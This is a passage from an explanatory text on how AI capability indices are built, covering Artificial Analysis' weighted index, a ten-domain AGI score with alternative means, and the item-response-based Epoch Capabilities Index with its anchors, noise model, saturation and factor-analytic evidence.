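| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (work with long documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source code) | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks in a command line) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific tasks in a command line) | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% |
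| General | AA-Omniscience (10% accuracy, 5% avoiding made-up answers) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond (knowledge and reasoning questions) | 10% |

The index is an arithmetic mean, mostly of plain percentages. The exception is AA-Briefcase, whose Elo rating Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points to the component and 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would raise the effect on the index to 1.5 points. The divisor thus acts as a second weight on AA-Briefcase, in addition to the stated 15%, and readers could easily miss it.

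Missing scores are a minor problem because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. It retries a failed request up to 30 times and doesn't publish results if failures persist. If a developer's own safeguards block a question on every available service, the model may lose points on that question, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect negligible.

The weights in an index are a judgement about what users need. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets different weights for different professions according to how often their work calls for each capability. Its finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% of the weight to office projects and 25% to business knowledge. An accountant and a physicist could reasonably rank the same models differently using the same test results.

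Revisions have changed the index more than most new models have. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first on version 4.1.1 with a score of 63, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 61 on that version. On version 4.3, which followed in September, Astra scores 53 and Opus 5 scores 51. Both scores fell and the models' order reversed, although neither model had become worse.

In between, Artificial Analysis had removed GPQA Diamond as saturated and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 then brought in a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a customer-service test with AutomationBench-AA. These changes are sensible, and they also raised the weight on tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 45%, which makes the index harder to manipulate. But a chart that joined the versions would show the best score falling by ten points within weeks of a strong new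 release.

Artificial Analysis also rescores older models, so models can be compared within a version, but the size of a gain still depends on the version. Astra was 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.2 and 6 points ahead on version 4.3. Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for about 1.9 of those 6 points, because Astra leads by 19.2 points on that test, which has a 10% weight. In October, version 5.0 gave half of its weight to tests that were new or replaced earlier editions.

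Smaller technical changes matter when the leaders are close. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade answers on three tests and updated another test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7, more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra on that version.

A total can also hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude Fable 5.1 tied with Astra at 53 on version 4.3, though it did better on office projects and scientific programming and worse on Terminal-Bench and business software. Raschka's online gallery of model profiles lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science, so the total is of little use to someone who needs a model for science.

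### Ten domains with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses an average to measure how close a model comes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), on a scale from 0% to 100%. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains, worth 10 points each, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of cognitive tests.

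| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights for a clear purpose, to favour breadth, but the score still depends on that choice. For example, long-term memory takes up two of the ten domains, storage and retrieval. If they had merged these two and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%. They also say that the score does not directly predict automation or economic effects.

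The main objection is that a zero in one domain lowers the total score by only 10 points. GPT-5 cannot retain new information from its experience, according to these tests, but a model with the same zero and perfect scores elsewhere would still get 90%. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) considers the framework a major improvement over narrow leaderboards but objects that it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. He argues that failures in different domains are not equivalent, because a system with vast knowledge but no speed lacks something useful, whereas a system that can't store anything new lacks a part of general intelligence itself.

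*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes issue with the arithmetic mean and proposes a score based on coherence across the domains. A generalised mean shows how much depends on this choice. For ten domain scores between 0 and 1, it is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*)/10)^(1/*p*).

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* falls to 0 it approaches the geometric mean. The lower *p* is, the less a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another.

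| Exponent *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean addresses the objection, but it gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0% and so shows none of the progress between them, including seven points in reasoning and six in mathematics. It is also unstable near zero. If GPT-5 reached 1% of the human standard in memory storage, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 39%. A power mean with an exponent of 0.5 is a compromise between the arithmetic and geometric means, though the data give no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.7.

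Another option is to keep the average, publish the lowest domain score next to it, and require a minimum score in every domain before calling a system general. This makes clear which failures are disqualifying. Choosing the minimum is also a judgement, but it is easier to debate than the choice of an exponent.

### Testing how much the choices matter

No calculation can settle all these choices, so the builder should find out which ones affect the result. The OECD handbook recommends checking how the index changes when the builder adds or drops single indicators, or changes the rescaling method, the treatment of missing data, the weights or the aggregation method. It compares building an index to craftsmanship and says that an index is justified by its fitness for purpose and its acceptance by peers.

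For two models and two benchmarks, the effect of the weights is easy to calculate. With raw scores, A beats B whenever the easy benchmark has more than 44% of the weight. Equal weighting gives it 50%, only 6 points more. If every weight from 30% to 70% seems equally reasonable, A leads for 64% of that range, and reporting that share is more honest than reporting "55 against 54".

With more benchmarks, dropping them one at a time is worthwhile. Suppose model P scores 80, 60, 40 and 20 on four benchmarks, Q scores 71, 65, 45 and 15, and R scores 60, 50, 30 and 48.

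| Version of the index | P | Q | R | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 50.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | P |
| Without benchmark 1 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.7 | R |
| Without benchmark 2 | 46.7 | 43.7 | 46.0 | P |
| Without benchmark 3 | 53.3 | 50.3 | 52.7 | P |
| Without benchmark 4 | 60.0 | 60.3 | 46.7 | Q |
| Each score divided by the best | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | P |
| Geometric mean | 44.3 | 42.0 | 45.6 | R |

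P comes first in four of the seven versions, and each of the other models comes first at least once. Removing benchmark 1 reverses the whole order. If a builder published only the first row, readers would not know that the ranking depends on the version.

A fuller analysis varies several choices at once. Five sets of benchmarks (all four, and each set of three), three conversions and two means make 30 versions. The builder can run each version with a thousand random sets of weights, then report how often each model comes first and the range of ranks it receives. The shares of first places depend on which alternatives the builder considered reasonable, so they are not probabilities that a model is the best. The analysis should also repeat the calculation on random resamples of the questions, because chance would still produce differences in scores even if everyone agreed on the weights.

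The same check works on published indices. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same rounded total, but Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. If the unrounded totals were also equal, dropping Terminal-Bench would put Fable 5.1 ahead by 0.8 points, and doubling its weight would put Astra ahead by the same margin.

Dropping any one domain from the ten-domain score leaves GPT-5 with a total between 52% and 63%, so the claim that it is 57% of the way to AGI depends a good deal on which domains are included. But GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead.

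## Estimating one capability scale from many benchmarks

A weighted average needs a score for every model on every benchmark, and someone has to decide how much a point on each benchmark is worth. Schools face a similar problem when pupils in different years sit different exam papers, because 70% on an easy paper may take less skill than 50% on a hard one. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, makes their results comparable by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together.

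The chance of a right answer follows the same logistic curve that Krumdick and colleagues started from, with an ability for each pupil and a difficulty and a slope for each question. A computer estimates all these quantities together, because a question counts as hard if able pupils fail it, and pupils count as able if they pass hard questions. It starts with rough guesses, compares the predicted answers with the real ones, and adjusts the guesses until the predictions fit as well as they can.

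### The ECI formula

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability (the published ECI value), *D* and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and σ is the logistic function. On the logit scale, the formula is α(*C* − *D*), so each additional point of capability adds α logits.

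Epoch AI illustrates the slope with the five-attempt coding test WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

For ARC-AGI at a capability of 140, the exponent is 0.21 × (140 − 145.4) = −1.13, which gives 24%. Epoch AI's 25% presumably comes from a slope with more decimal places. Raising capability from 140 to 150 adds 47 points on ARC-AGI but only 20 on WeirdML.

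A benchmark's slope reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose every task has a slope of 0.3 and a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should then solve 80% of them. If half the tasks are instead 10 points easier and half are 10 points harder, the same model should solve 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. The average difficulty is the same, but the benchmark's curve is much flatter.

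### How shared models link benchmarks

Two models can get comparable ECI values without sharing a benchmark, as long as other models connect them. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, each with a slope of 0.1. An old model has taken only the easy one, a new model has taken only the hard one, and both scored 50%. By the formula, each model's capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took, so comparing the models only requires finding the gap between the two difficulties.

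A bridge model that was tested on both benchmarks can supply the difference in difficulty. If it scores 80% on the easy benchmark, its capability is ln(4)/0.1 = 13.9 points above that benchmark's difficulty. If it scores 20% on the hard one, its capability is 13.9 points below that benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore 27.7 points harder than the easy one, and the new model is 27.7 points ahead of the old one.

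Any error in the bridge's scores carries over into this comparison. If the bridge's score on the hard benchmark should have been 22% rather than 20%, the gap shrinks by 1.2 points. The same error matters more when a score is near 0% or 100%. For a bridge that scored 98% on the easy benchmark and 2% on the hard one, changing the 2% to 4% shrinks the gap by 7.1 points. Using more bridges helps because their chance errors average out, but not if they all come from one developer that trained its models for the hard benchmark.

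In an early set of results from Epoch AI, five models had scores on both GSM8K (school word problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems), which links the two benchmarks. The last column below is the logit of the GSM8K score minus the logit of the OTIS score.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 6.8 |
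| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 4% | 4.7 |

If the two benchmarks had equal slopes and no noise, all five differences would be the same. They range from 4.7 to 7.0, largely because all five models scored near the bottom of OTIS, where solving one or two more problems changes the logit a lot. Other benchmarks of medium difficulty also connect the models, so the ECI does not depend on this link alone.

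With no overlap, the data would split into two unconnected groups. Adding 50 points to every capability and difficulty in one group would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so no calculation could recover the distance between the groups. With very little overlap, a program can still estimate that distance, but the estimate depends on a few scores. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the two sets of ECI values are not directly comparable because too few scores connect the internal results to the public ones.

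### A scale without a natural zero or unit

Even when every benchmark has plenty of links, the scores still don't determine the scale's zero or the size of a point. The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves all expected scores unchanged. It also multiplies that difference by α, so doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves them unchanged too.

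Two fixed points settle both, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If *c* is a model's capability on whatever scale the fitting program happened to use, and *c*_S and *c*_G are those of the two anchors, then

ECI = 130 + 20(*c* − *c*_S)/(*c*_G − *c*_S).

The anchor values of 130 and 150 are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scale also has no maximum. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that the anchors may change, and that a model's value can move when new results arrive for other models, because the program fits everything together. In the early edition, o3 was at 144.3, 5.7 points behind GPT-5, and in a later table it is at 147.1, 2.9 points behind. Some of that shift probably comes from a change in how Epoch AI combines a model's settings,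 but anyone who quotes a gap between two models should give the date of the edition.

Epoch AI also describes the scale as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI progress, objects that modelling assumptions set these intervals. It makes the same point about IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

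Rewriting the formula supports the objection. If θ = e^*C* and δ = e^*D*, the expected score becomes

θ^α/(θ^α + δ^α).

This version predicts the same scores, so benchmark data cannot show which scale is right. But equal steps in *C* are equal ratios in θ, so steady growth in *C* is exponential growth in θ. The ECI's own scale does have a concrete meaning, because ten more points always multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by the same factor, which for ARC-AGI is e^2.1, or about 8.

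### The first version

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the index. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the five authors were DeepMind researchers. The team used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. From these scores they estimated one capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, which left roughly five scores for each unknown. They excluded models with three scores or fewer, and report that varying this rule made little difference.

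The program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then searched for values that minimised the sum of squared differences between actual and expected scores, plus a small penalty on large parameters (L² regularisation, with a strength of 0.1). Without the penalty, the capability estimate for a model with perfect scores on every test would grow without limit. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

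On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4, at 1.60, converts to an ECI of 125.0, close to the 125.7 in Epoch AI's early edition. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting the numbers by comparing them with a familiar improvement. For example, they estimate that o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The measure of uncertainty was rather makeshift. Each model's error bar showed how far its estimated capability could move from the best-fitting value before the total error rose by 5%. This indicates how sensitive the fit is to that estimate, but the bar doesn't correspond to any particular probability of containing the true value.

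### The present version

The current index keeps the formula but now fits it with Bayesian estimation, which starts with a range of possible values for every unknown and gives more weight to those that make the observed scores likely. This gives a probability distribution for each capability and difficulty rather than a single best fit. Epoch AI publishes the mean of a model's capability distribution as its ECI, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

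| | First version | Present version |
|---|---|---|
| Method | regularised least squares | Bayesian estimation with a beta distribution |
| Noise | errors of equal size count equally | one noise level per benchmark, smaller near 0% and 100% |
| Inclusion rule | at least four scores | at least four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Uncertainty | change that raises the total error by 5% | 90% interval |

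The starting ranges for capability and difficulty are wide and flat, and neither version uses release dates, developers or training compute. Any trend in the index over time therefore comes from the scores, not from an assumption about progress.

To compare an actual score with the expected score μ, the present version needs a distribution of possible scores around μ. Epoch AI chose the beta distribution because it stays between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

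2η√(μ(1 − μ)),

where η is the benchmark's noise level, which equals the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. The program estimates η separately for each benchmark because some produce much noisier results than others.

This changes how much a miss counts. Suppose η is 5 percentage points and a model scores 8 points below expectation. If the expected score was 50%, the miss is 1.6 standard deviations, which is nothing unusual. If it was 98%, the standard deviation is only 1.4 points, and the miss is almost six of them. Least squares treated both misses alike. (The beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first moves such scores to 0.1% and 99.9%.)

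Under the new inclusion rule, a model enters the index once it has four scores between 10% and 90%. All its scores then count, including those outside that range. Epoch AI does not explain the rule, but scores near 0% or 100% are consistent with a wide range of capabilities, so a model with only such scores would get a very imprecise value.

For each plausible set of values, the program converts capabilities to the published scale so that the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score exactly 130 and 150. The anchors therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. For a model far above GPT-5, uncertainty about the distance between the anchors widens the interval. If that distance could be 5% smaller or larger, a model near 170 moves by about 2 points, which is 5% of its 40-point distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

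Published intervals show roughly how precise the estimates are. Epoch AI's later table has o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and o1-mini at 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. For o3 the interval is 145.3 to 148.5, and for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro it is 142.6 to 147.3. The o3 and Gemini intervals overlap, but the order of the two models can be more certain than the overlap suggests, because their estimates share many of the same benchmarks. If one of these is harder than estimated, both models move up together. With the Bayesian version, it would be better to count how often o3 comes out ahead across the plausible sets of values than to compare intervals.

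### The data and how Epoch AI prepares them

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models in September 2026. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, it relies on scores that developers report.

Epoch AI rescales some scores before fitting. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%, so a raw score *s* becomes (*s* − 0.25)/0.75, and 70% becomes 60%. Epoch AI also scales up scores on benchmarks with known faults so that the highest possible score is 100%. The original FrontierMath Tier 4 had faults in 40% of its problems, so GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% becomes 31/0.6, or 52%. If a model has scores on both the original and the corrected version of a tier, Epoch AI uses only the score on the corrected version.

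The correction for faulty tasks assumes that no model can pass them, so it would not work for SWE-bench Verified. With the 84% ceiling from OpenAI's audit, it would raise Claude Fable 5's score from 95% to 113%.

### How well the estimates hold up

Ho and colleagues checked whether a model's single capability value could reproduce its scores on separate benchmarks. The formula explained on average 71% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.71) for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. This is a good fit for such a simple formula, but they had used the same scores to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A stronger test would be to fit the formula to some of the scores and predict the rest.

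Very large errors on individual scores can also accompany an average *R*². In Epoch AI's early edition, the language model Falcon-40B and the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B both had an ECI of about 104, but Falcon scored 25% on GSM8K and Qwen scored 66%. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others, which would also affect comparisons with closed models.

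A more independent check used METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues picked about 60% of the models in METR's data at random, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested it on the remaining 40%. The *R*² was 0.85. GPQA Diamond scores alone gave 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average time horizon for every model, which is surprising because it tests coding and METR's tasks are mostly about software.

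The line they fitted is

time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58),

with *C* on the scale of the first version and the horizon in minutes. For GPT-4 it gives 3.8 minutes, very near METR's estimate of about 4. For GPT-5 it gives 181 minutes, a third more than the 137 that METR measured on its original suite. The horizon doubles whenever *C* rises by ln(2)/3.69 = 0.19, or about 4.5 ECI points, which agrees with Epoch AI's rule of thumb at the launch of the index that 5 points correspond to a doubling.

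The *R*² of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because newer models have higher capabilities and longer time horizons. The index would correlate strongly with time horizons even if it only measured how recent a model is. The result would be more convincing if the index also predicted which of several models released around the same time has the longest horizon. Nobody can repeat the original check with the current index, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks that go into it.

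Ho and colleagues also compared the rankings with users' impressions and found broad agreement. For example, GPT-5 ranks above o3, and FrontierMath Tier 4 ranks as much harder than VPCT, a test of visual physics. This check catches little beyond gross errors, since almost any sensible average would rank GPT-5 above o3. The order of models with similar scores is debatable. The first version put o3-mini at 2.29 and Claude Opus 4 at 2.26, but many programmers would probably reverse that order.

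### Why new benchmarks can look too hard

At first, a new, difficult benchmark often has only scores near zero, which are compatible with very different difficulties. Suppose several models with a capability of 150 score 2% on it, or −3.9 in logits. The benchmark's difficulty is then about 169 if its slope is 0.21, and about 199 if its slope is 0.08. We can't tell from these scores alone which combination of slope and difficulty is correct.

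Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Their estimates put the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, well beyond the best models of late 2025, but GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4 in September 2026. This is a reason not to treat an early difficulty estimate as a measure of how much work remains, though it doesn't prove that the estimate was too high, because models also improved a lot in that time.

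An inflated difficulty can also inflate capabilities. If the program estimates a benchmark's difficulty at 199, the first model to score 50% on it appears, from that score alone, to have a capability of 199. The model's other scores lower the capability estimate, and the new score lowers the difficulty estimate. Both may still be too high until more models make progress on the benchmark.

### Selective reporting and mixed harnesses

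Suppose a developer tests a model on eight benchmarks and publishes the four scores that most exceed expectations. If the eight scores differ from expectations only by chance, the published four will be about 0.73 standard deviations too high on average. With a noise level of 5 percentage points and expected scores near 50%, that is 3.6 points. This would make the model's ECI about 0.7 too high if all four benchmarks had ARC-AGI's slope, or about 1.8 too high if they had WeirdML's.

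Epoch AI counters selective reporting with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering. This works best for prominent models. For a model with only four usable scores, one or two selected results still have a lot of influence on the estimate.

Differences between harnesses add a more systematic error. Epoch AI's own tests use consistent settings, while many outside scores come from testers who chose their own tools and prompts. DeepSeek R1-0528's two scores on SWE-bench Verified, 33% and 57.6%, differ by one logit, so on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 they would imply capabilities 10 points apart. Including the model's scores on other benchmarks would reduce this gap but not remove it.

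Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, because it wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Models tested in many settings therefore have more chances of a lucky high score, and famous models get tested the most.

### A benchmark split in two counts twice

In schools, IRT uses students' answers to individual questions. The ECI instead uses each model's average score on a benchmark, because Epoch AI wanted to include a wide variety of benchmarks and question-level results are not available for many of them. A model's results on the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU are therefore reduced to one number, as are its results on the 41 scored problems of FrontierMath Tier 4.

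Ho and colleagues acknowledge that randomly splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately gives it about twice the weight, although this adds no new information. Suppose three equally precise benchmarks imply capabilities of 150, 150 and 156 for a model, for an average of 152. Splitting the third benchmark into two halves that each imply 156 raises the average to 153.

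Splitting a benchmark in half may still nearly double its weight in the present version, even though the program estimates noise and a half with fewer questions is noisier. Most of the noise may have nothing to do with the number of questions. On a 400-question benchmark with scores near 50%, chance in the questions contributes a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Suppose models also differ by a standard deviation of 8 points because some suit this kind of test better than others. The total standard deviation is then 8.4 points for the whole benchmark and 8.7 for each half. Each half keeps about 92% of the original weight, so together they count 1.84 times as much as the whole benchmark did. The program would also be overconfident, because it treats a strength that both halves share as two independent pieces of evidence.

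The list includes several closely related benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Including both tests in a pair is useful because together they cover a wider range of difficulty than either alone. But a developer that is especially good at ARC Prize's puzzles gets credit for that twice. Fitting the formula to individual questions would reduce this double counting, but a benchmark with 16,000 questions would then have far more influence than one with 41, unless someone chose weights by hand.

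### The information in a near-ceiling score

A benchmark measures capability only within a limited range, much as a kitchen scale that stops at 5 kilograms shows the same reading for a 6-kilogram bag and a 60-kilogram bag. Benchmarks lose their ability to distinguish between models more gradually, and we can calculate how fast with the ECI formula.

Near an expected score μ, the logistic curve rises by αμ(1 − μ) for each point of capability. Dividing the noise in the score by this rate gives the approximate error in *C* from a single benchmark:

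error in *C* ≈ 2η/(α√(μ(1 − μ))).

With a noise level of 5 percentage points, the errors are as follows.

| Score | Error in *C*, slope 0.21 | Error in *C*, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 12.6 |

The error in a model's estimated capability is five times as large at a score of 99% as at 50%. Averaging over *n* independent benchmarks divides the error by √*n*, so it takes about 25 benchmarks with scores of 99% to estimate capability as precisely as one with a score of 50%. This is optimistic because it assumes that noise shrinks near the ceiling. If the noise stayed at 5 points, the error at 99% with the steeper slope would be 24 points of capability.

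The table also shows that a steep slope makes a benchmark more precise near its difficulty. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would measure models' capability more precisely within about 18 points of the shared difficulty of 145.4. Above a capability of about 163, WeirdML would be more precise because its curve has flattened less. Similarly, test writers with a fixed number of tasks can either make them all about equally hard and measure a narrow range well, or vary the difficulty and measure a wide range less precisely.

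Assuming the wrong ceiling for a benchmark distorts capability estimates most when scores are near the ceiling. Suppose the true ceiling is 97%, but the index assumes 100%, and the slope is 0.21. The index then underestimates capability by 0.3 points for a model that scores 50% and by 4.4 points for one that scores 95%.

Small benchmarks make the problem worse. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 scored problems in the corrected Tier 4. If that benchmark had a slope of 0.21, solving one fewer problem would have lowered the capability implied by this score alone by 3.4 points, and solving one more would have raised it by 15. The 15-point rise depends on Epoch AI entering a perfect score as 99.9%. If it entered 99.99% instead, the rise would be 26 points.

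### In what sense the index escapes saturation

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof", which is true of comparisons over time. A saturated benchmark still helps place the older models it can separate, and the models it shares with other benchmarks link those older models to newer ones. It also doesn't hold the index down as it would a plain average. In the index's formula, scores rise slowly near the ceiling, so a rise from 95% to 97% can count as a real gain in capability, whereas a plain average counts it as only 2 points.

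Estimating the capability of the newest models still requires benchmarks that they have not saturated. When Anthropic placed its benchmarks and Claude Mythos Preview on the same scale, most of the benchmarks fell below the model's level, which widened the uncertainty in its score. If a model scored 99% on everything, the data would only show that its capability is well above the difficulty of every benchmark. A stronger successor might get the same scores, and the index could not reliably separate the two.

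A model that scores above 90% on all but three benchmarks would not get an ECI under the current inclusion rule. Epoch AI therefore needs to keep adding harder tests that overlap with the existing ones. A test on which only the newest model scores above zero would add very little, because no weaker model's score could connect it to the rest of the scale.

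## Testing whether one number can stand for unrelated tasks

The ECI gives each model a single capability value. Under its formula, a model with a higher value should score higher on every benchmark, whether the test is about code, chemistry or maps. Real scores follow this rule only roughly, and how closely depends on which benchmarks and models are in the sample.

People call two benchmarks unrelated for different reasons. Their content may differ, as with history questions and bug reports. They may require different skills, such as recalling facts and planning a long task. Or their scores may be uncorrelated, so a model's result on one test doesn't help predict its result on the other.

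Benchmarks with different content usually have correlated scores. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship). The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for two from different categories.

Tasks from one suite can also be nearly uncorrelated. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Two tasks about looking up the attributes of listed objects had a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars was only 0.11. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* therefore groups benchmarks by which models do well on them rather than by content.

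### From a table of correlations to a common factor

Suppose two mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks have the following correlations.

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis first rescales every benchmark to a variance of 1, so the total variance of the four benchmarks is 4. The first component, the weighted sum on which the models differ most, gives all four benchmarks equal weight and has a variance of 3, or 75% of the total. The second component, mathematics minus coding, accounts for 15%, and the other two account for 5% each.

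If *n* benchmarks all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share is

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*.

The first component would still explain 20% of the variance if the five benchmarks were uncorrelated, and chance raises this figure in a small sample. Parallel analysis checks for this by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models and recalculating the first component's share. When Krakauer did this with seven models and five benchmarks, the share exceeded 58% in one out of twenty shuffles.

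Unlike principal component analysis, factor analysis separates what benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each one, such as its answer format or faulty questions. A model would reproduce the table exactly if a general factor accounted for 60% of each benchmark's variance, a factor for its field for 20%, and a part specific to the benchmark for the remaining 20%. Two mathematics tests would share the general and field factors, giving a correlation of 0.8, while a mathematics test and a coding test would share only the general factor, giving 0.6. The general factor's share is smaller than the first component's 75% because principal component analysis does not separate out the variance specific to each benchmark.

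Another analyst could explain the same table without a general factor, by assuming one ability for mathematics and one for coding that correlate at 0.75. Both explanations predict the same correlations, so a report of several correlated factors contradicts a report of one general factor less than it seems to.

### What the studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) made early use of factor analysis on language models. They analysed results for 29 models on 27 tasks from the HELM suite and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.56. They concluded that capability is not a single ability and reported three factors, which they identified as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. However, 29 models are few for so many tasks, and the fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70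 when social scientists usually want at least 0.90.

They also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). If the same training raises one ability and lowers another, an average of the two may barely change.

Within a year, enough new open models had been released to allow a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, many of them near copies of one another, and removed the most similar ones, which left 591. They found a strong general factor across all 12 tests and one smaller factor that combined reading and knowledge, although they had expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. They got much the same results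 from less strictly filtered samples.

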